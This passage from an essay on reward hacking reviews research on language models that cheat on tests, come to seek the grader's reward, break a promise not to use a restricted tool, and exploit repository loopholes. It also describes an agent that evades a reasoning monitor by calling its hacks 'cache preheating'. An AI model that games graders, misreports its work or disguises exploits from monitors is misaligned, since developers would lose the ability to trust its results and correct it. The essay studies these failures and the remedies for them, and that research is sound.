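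Both senses often apply at once, as when a coding model learns to tamper with tests because tampering earned reward. But training with a judge that favours flattery can make a model more flattering without it cheating on any task. According to the essay, a model can also learn to cheat on tasks without any faulty reward. The two senses largely merge in a model that reasons about what its grader will reward.

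*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* reports an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini solved coding problems that each had one incorrect test case. A program could pass every test only by treating that case specially. A system prompt encouraged the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this, and it did so 28 percent of the time. The researchers then kept only the honest solutions and trained the model on them without the prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more often than before training. When they trained it on honest solutions with the prompt still in place, it cheated less.

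This differs from both the boat and CoinRun because no reward had favoured cheating and the new problems came from the same source as the old ones. The labels were perfect for the final answers, but the model also learned to imitate the reasoning before each answer, and that reasoning is the likely explanation. Half of these passages mentioned the test cases, and in about a third the model stated an intention to pass them. In one, the model considered a workaround for the incorrect tests and then wrote the correct function.

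The experiment used 146 examples, and the researchers did not try training on the answers alone, which would test this explanation. With GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, the same training reduced cheating, though by less than ordinary training did. The researchers also think the effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat. Still, the effect shows that cheating on a stated task does not prove the reward was faulty. Someone who sees only the cheating can't tell whether the model learned an exploit, picked up a habit from its training text, or carried over something that was useful elsewhere.

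### Whose input, whose error, which target

We can decide whether a failure is a shortcut by asking which system's input contains the misleading feature, which system is wrong by the standard of its own task, and whether that standard is the right one.

| Case | Whose input misleads | Whose error | Which target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The agent's (the end of the level) | The agent's | Reaching the coin, which is right |
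| Planted phrase | The judge's (a stock opening) | The judge's | People's choices, which are right often enough |
| Wrong drawer | The judge's (a moving drawer) | The judge's | For the policy, a score that is sometimes wrong |
| Robot hand | The evaluator's (overlap in a flat picture) | The evaluator's | For the reward function and the policy, a mistaken verdict |
| Looping boat | Nobody's | The designers', in choosing the score | Points, which are wrong |

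The comparison holds when a learner receives the misleading input and is wrong by a correct standard. In the drawer case, this is true of the judge but not the policy, which is why hiding the upper drawer's movement from the judge was enough.

A judge may favour flattery because it has learned a shortcut or because people prefer flattery themselves. Lu and colleagues trace the problem partly to people, who may prefer longer or more agreeable answers without meaning to. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by showing people pairs of answers that differ only in flattery. If people choose at random and the judge still favours the flattering answer, the judge has a shortcut, and adding those pairs to its training data should weaken the shortcut. If people also choose the flattering answer, the judge has predicted their choice correctly, and training on those pairs would teach it to reward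 flattery more.

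## What remedies for shortcuts do to exploits

The standard remedy for a shortcut is more varied training data, such as photographs of cows on beaches or CoinRun levels with the coin in different places. Developers can try the same remedy for exploits by training an agent in many environments. How well this works depends on how many of those environments reward the exploit.

### How variety can starve an exploit

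A boat that can't tell one track from another must either loop on all of them or race on all of them. If looping earns 30 points on a track with a lagoon and nothing on other tracks, and racing earns 9 points on average, then looping is better only when more than 30 percent of the tracks have a lagoon. When 5 percent have one, looping averages 1.5 points and the boat learns to race.

A boat that can tell the tracks apart could still learn to loop on those five, but slowly, because it would get little practice there. The *Beam Model Technical Report* measures the spread of a behaviour by its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of runs that show the behaviour to runs that don't. Suppose a behaviour starts in one run in a thousand, and each update in an environment where it is rewarded adds 0.1 to its log-odds there. The developers can run 100 updates, either all in one environment or split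 across ten. The table gives the share of runs that show the behaviour in each environment at the end.

| Behaviour | One environment, 100 updates (%) | Ten environments, 10 updates each (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A trick that works in only one environment | 96 | 0.3 |
| A habit that pays everywhere and transfers fully | 96 | 96 |
| A habit that pays everywhere and transfers by 30 percent | 96 | 4 |

Full transfer means that an update in one environment adds just as much to the log-odds in the other nine. With 30 percent transfer, it adds 0.03 in each of them. Spreading the same training over ten environments almost stops the agent from learning the local trick. But the trick still earns reward, and ten times as much training would bring the probability of using it back to 96 percent.

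### What pays everywhere

Varying the training environments does not suppress a habit that transfers fully between them. One such habit might be *reward-seeking*, which means reasoning about what the grader will reward and acting on that instead of on the task, since most training environments for language models have a grader. The grader is whatever scores the output, such as a test suite or a learned judge.

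*Physics of RL*, a blog post from early 2026, uses a toy model to examine when training would produce a reward-seeker. In each environment, some runs involve reasoning about reward and the others use a local rule of thumb. The *skill gap* is the difference in expected reward between the two kinds of run. *Learnability* is how fast each skill improves with practice. The more common skill improves faster because each run practises only the skill it uses. *Transfer* is how much an update in one environment strengthens a skill, or the habit of reasoning about reward, in other environments.

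In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with a higher skill and the local rule doesn't catch up quickly, or if it starts level and improves much faster. Both can eventually reach a perfect score, so reward-seeking has no advantage left if the local rule gets there early. Adding more environments of the same kind acts like making the skills easier to learn, because practice carries over between environments. If the skill of getting reward transfers well, reward-seeking usually wins once there are enough environments. With an initial skill gap, the number needed grows as reward-seeking becomes rarer at the start, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. Simulations with less uniform environments showed the same trend, as long as reward-seeking helped on average and transferred no worse than the local skills.

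The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does not help runs that reason about reward. The post calls this "probably pretty unrealistic". One commenter wanted the toy model to include a cost for each skill. The commenter argued that if reward-seeking works only on top of local skill, a model would do better to develop that skill further and skip the reasoning about reward.

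In December, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a more general theory called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can address the cause of a misaligned trait. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several training pipelines. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. With a fixed budget, as in the table, a general habit can become more common simply because each local skill gets less practice. *Physics of RL* instead lets training continue until nothing changes.

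It may be possible to predict whether a trait will strengthen or weaken before it spreads. Soubki and colleagues tracked a language model's internal features over 20 training steps on school-level maths problems. A feature's correlation with reward at the start was associated with whether it later strengthened or weakened, although the size and course of the change varied between features.

A strategy that earns reward in every environment is not necessarily an exploit. Another commenter on *Physics of RL* considered defining reward-seeking by how well it generalises, but rejected this because arithmetic probably generalises well too. Someone replied that most of the abstract reasoning skills people want models to learn probably do as well. Varied training would favour both careful arithmetic and a habit of searching for the grading script, because both earn reward across many environments.

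Reward-seeking may not be the general motive that training favours most, since Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes it as one of a family of simple motivations that fit training equally well. According to the essay, it is also far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers can, for example, use inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for or permits the exploit, so that a model can exploit the environment without disobeying its instructions.

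### Why more examples may not expose a reward-seeker

In CoinRun, the designers could move the coin so that running right no longer earned a reward. The same remedy for reward-seeking would require training examples in which doing what the grader rewards earns no reward, and no such examples can exist.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model whose goal is to do the task and a model whose goal is the grader's approval (a reward-seeker) can behave identically throughout training, as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour. On this account, if the grader makes a mistake, the reward-seeker gets more reward. Adding examples with a more accurate grader would remove that advantage, but the reward-seeker would still do as well as the model whose goal is the task.

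A reward-seeker therefore differs from the looping boat, which can learn to circle without representing its reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary of the study on OpenAI's alignment blog, gives the example of a coding model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. This is reward hacking, but it could be a narrow habit that involves no reasoning about reward. Conversely, a reward-seeker can behave well as long as it expects good behaviour to score well.

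### Changing what o3 believed about its grader

Because the two kinds of model can behave alike, Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader. They studied checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from a training run focused on capabilities, with no safety training.

They fine-tuned the checkpoints on invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, that presented false claims as fact. They did this rather than state the grader's wishes in the prompt, because a capable model may take such a statement for a test. Each set of claims used about 4,600 documents. The documents described what the grader and other parties preferred but not how AI models behaved, so the models had no examples of that behaviour to imitate.

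One copy of a checkpoint learned, for example, that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and that users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learned the opposite. The measure of reward-seeking is

grader gap = rate(grader wants *f*, users want not-*f*) − rate(grader wants not-*f*, users want *f*),

where *f* is a feature such as list comprehensions and the rate is how often a copy's code has it. A second party with opposite wishes is necessary because a model that hears only about the grader may infer that users want the same thing, and write list comprehensions to please them.

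The first experiments used three harmless choices of style: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or stopping when one occurs. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour trended upwards during training, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

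Another experiment set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it needed that tool to complete the task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded completion and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion (%) | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty (%) | Gap (points) |
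|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often, close to 87 percent of the time, before it saw any of the documents. Most of the large gap therefore came from the model breaking fewer promises when it believed the grader wanted honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. The gap between the copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

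Højmark and colleagues also tested the measure on models whose tendencies they knew. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests had an average gap of 86 points for list comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Højmark and colleagues report that a similar version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less, which matched Redwood's view that this model had picked up the cheating tendency less strongly. They also trained three models to please a particular party, and on short Python tasks the measure identified the right party each time.

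This is good evidence that reward-seeking grew during one large training run. It doesn't test the prediction about variety, because more training alone could have produced the trend, and nobody compared o3 with a version trained in fewer environments.

Other models show signs of something similar. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents easily hacked environments differently from other environments, and that this distinction grew over training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

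*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks, but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell why the results differ. The toy model allows for both results, since reward-seeking may never become common if it starts out too rare or there are too few environments. That explanation is only a guess, though, until someone measures skill gap, learnability and transfer in both models.

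### Patching environments during training

If an exploit spreads because it earns reward, the most direct remedy is to stop rewarding it. The developers of Beam used their equation to predict how changes to the reward function would suppress misbehaviour, and they report that the predictions were accurate. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, from a team at Tencent, compares this kind of remedy with several others in a single experiment.

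The agent was Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned it on 8,000 honest examples and 3,000 examples of hacking. The team then trained it with GRPO for 160 steps, with 256 attempts per step. Its tasks came from 256 code repositories in eight families, each with its own kind of loophole. In some, the agent could edit the tests or read stored answers. In others, it could return an object that counted as equal to any correct answer. The team counted an attempt as a hack if it passed the visible tests but failed a more complete check that was not used in training.

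Without a remedy, the rate of hacking changed little for the first 50 steps. Its ten-step average then passed 20 percent at step 72 and reached 66 percent in the last ten steps. Over the whole run, 36.9 percent of attempts were hacks. When the trained agent was tested on 120 new tasks whose loopholes were still open, 83 percent of its attempts were hacks. It solved 9.5 percent of these tasks correctly on an average attempt, barely more than the 9.1 percent before reinforcement learning.

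Training on eight kinds of loophole evidently did not prevent hacking. In 52 percent of its attempts, the agent exploited a loophole absent from its training, old snapshot files left in the repository, which the initial model had never exploited. It did not exploit another unfamiliar loophole, answers hidden in an encoded system variable. The experiment had no comparable run with only one family of loopholes, so it doesn't show whether variety made the hacking more general.

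The table compares the remedies. The last two columns give results on the 120 new tasks, first for an average attempt and then for at least one correct solution in eight attempts.

| Remedy | What it changes | Hacks during training (%) | Correct per attempt (%) | Correct within eight attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 36.9 | 9.5 | 21.7 |
| Holding the policy near its start | Policy | 30.5 | 8.4 | 22.5 |
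| Removing flagged tasks | Data | 44.6 | 9.6 | 21.7 |
| Masking flagged attempts | Data | 0.23 | 18.0 | 40.0 |
| Penalty from a monitor that reads everything | Reward | 39.6 | 11.6 | 24.2 |
| Penalty from a monitor that reads only code | Reward | 0.25 | 17.5 | 39.2 |
| Penalty from execution checks | Reward | 0.14 | 16.0 | 38.3 |
| Patching online and copying the patches | Verifier, and so the reward | 0.06 | 19.7 | 46.7 |

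Keeping the policy close to the starting model delayed the surge only from step 72 to step 83. The starting model had learned from 3,000 hacks, so it may have been a poor anchor. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalize changes in the states the policy visits. According to the Tencent team, earlier work on the benchmark these tasks come from found that this penalty lowered coding accuracy.

Removing a task after a suspected hack made matters worse. Each task gets 16 attempts at a time, so even rare false alarms soon remove it. If the checks wrongly flag 2 percent of correct solutions, a task whose 16 attempts are all correct has a 28 percent chance of removal each time it comes up. By step 55, the system had removed 251 of the 256 tasks, and with them nearly all the variety in the training data. Hacking rose sharply at step 57.

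Masking is milder because it keeps the task and only leaves the flagged attempt out of the update. This kept hacking to 0.23 percent of attempts, but it also left the agent with less to learn from. In 18 percent of cases, there were no differences in reward left for GRPO to compare.

How well penalties worked depended heavily on the monitor. One monitor, a larger language model, read the agent's reasoning and comments as well as its code. The agent learned to describe its exploits as routine engineering, in one case calling the loading of stored answers "cache preheating". After step 67, the monitor caught fewer than 1 percent of hacks. When the same monitor saw only the code, hacking stayed at 0.25 percent, but the monitor wrongly penalised 5.6 percent of valid solutions, about 86 for each real exploit it caught.

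The execution checks ignore the agent's explanations. They look for changes to protected tests, reads of data the program shouldn't use, and interference with the comparison of answers. They also rerun the program in a clean copy of the environment. Penalties based on these checks kept hacking to 0.14 percent. But correct programs that ran too slowly in the clean copy also lost their reward, and these outnumbered actual hacks by more than ten to one.

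### How the patches worked

Online repair used the same execution checks but did not change the reward for a flagged attempt. Instead, a flagged attempt led another language model to propose a patch. A program then tested whether the task and its scored tests were still intact, whether the known exploit now failed, and whether other correct solutions still passed. Patches that met all three conditions took effect in later steps, and the system also tried them on similar repositories. Eleven original patches and their copies repaired all 256 repositories.

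A false alarm does less damage when it leads to a proposed patch than when it leads to a penalty. If the checks flag a correct solution, a patch would have to make that solution fail while letting other correct solutions pass, which is generally impossible if the tests treat them alike. In two runs with online repair, 448 false alarms led to proposed patches, and the conditions for accepting a patch blocked every one. The agent also gained nothing by disguising an exploit in its explanations, because the checks did not use them.

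All the remedies with low rates of hacking roughly doubled the share of correct solutions per attempt. Patching did best on both measures, leading masking by 6.7 points within eight attempts but only 1.7 points per attempt. Each remedy seems to have had just one training run, so a small difference could be due to chance. On a separate, easier set of 64 tasks with unfamiliar loopholes, patching and the code-only monitor's penalty both reached 54.1 percent per attempt.

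In another run, the team patched environments only before training and copied those patches widely. This repaired 192 repositories and left the other 64, from two families, exploitable. Only 0.05 percent of attempts were hacks, compared with 37.2 percent when the team patched just nine repositories before training. The team thinks the remaining exploits were too rare for hacking to become common within 160 steps. This is the best evidence in the experiment that variety can suppress an exploit, because the agent spent most of its training in environments where hacking wasn't rewarded.

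Patching worked much less well on an agent that had already learned to hack. After an agent had trained under the penalty from the monitor that read everything, the team switched it to online repair for 80 steps. Hacks in training fell from 88.3 percent of attempts to zero within two steps. But an exploit that fails because of a patch no longer counts as a hack, so this drop doesn't show that the agent had stopped trying. On new tasks with open loopholes, 86 percent of its attempts were still hacks. The agent that had trained with online repair from the beginning never hacked on those tasks.

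The experiment also included 32 repositories that were locked down but had only two or three test cases each. One task was to find the largest common divisor obtainable from certain combinations of a number *a* with smaller numbers. The visible tests covered 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1. The agent learned to return 1 for every number of the form 2ᵏ − 1, but the answer for 15 is 5. This is close to a classifier's shortcut, since the rule fits every example in the tests and fails on others. The execution checks missed it because the agent hadn't touched any protected files.

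The remedy was also close to augmentation. The system ran passing programs on new inputs and added tests wherever it found disagreements. It got the expected outputs for those tests by running reference solutions that were already correct. The added tests cut hacking on these tasks from 22.3 to 2.1 percent.
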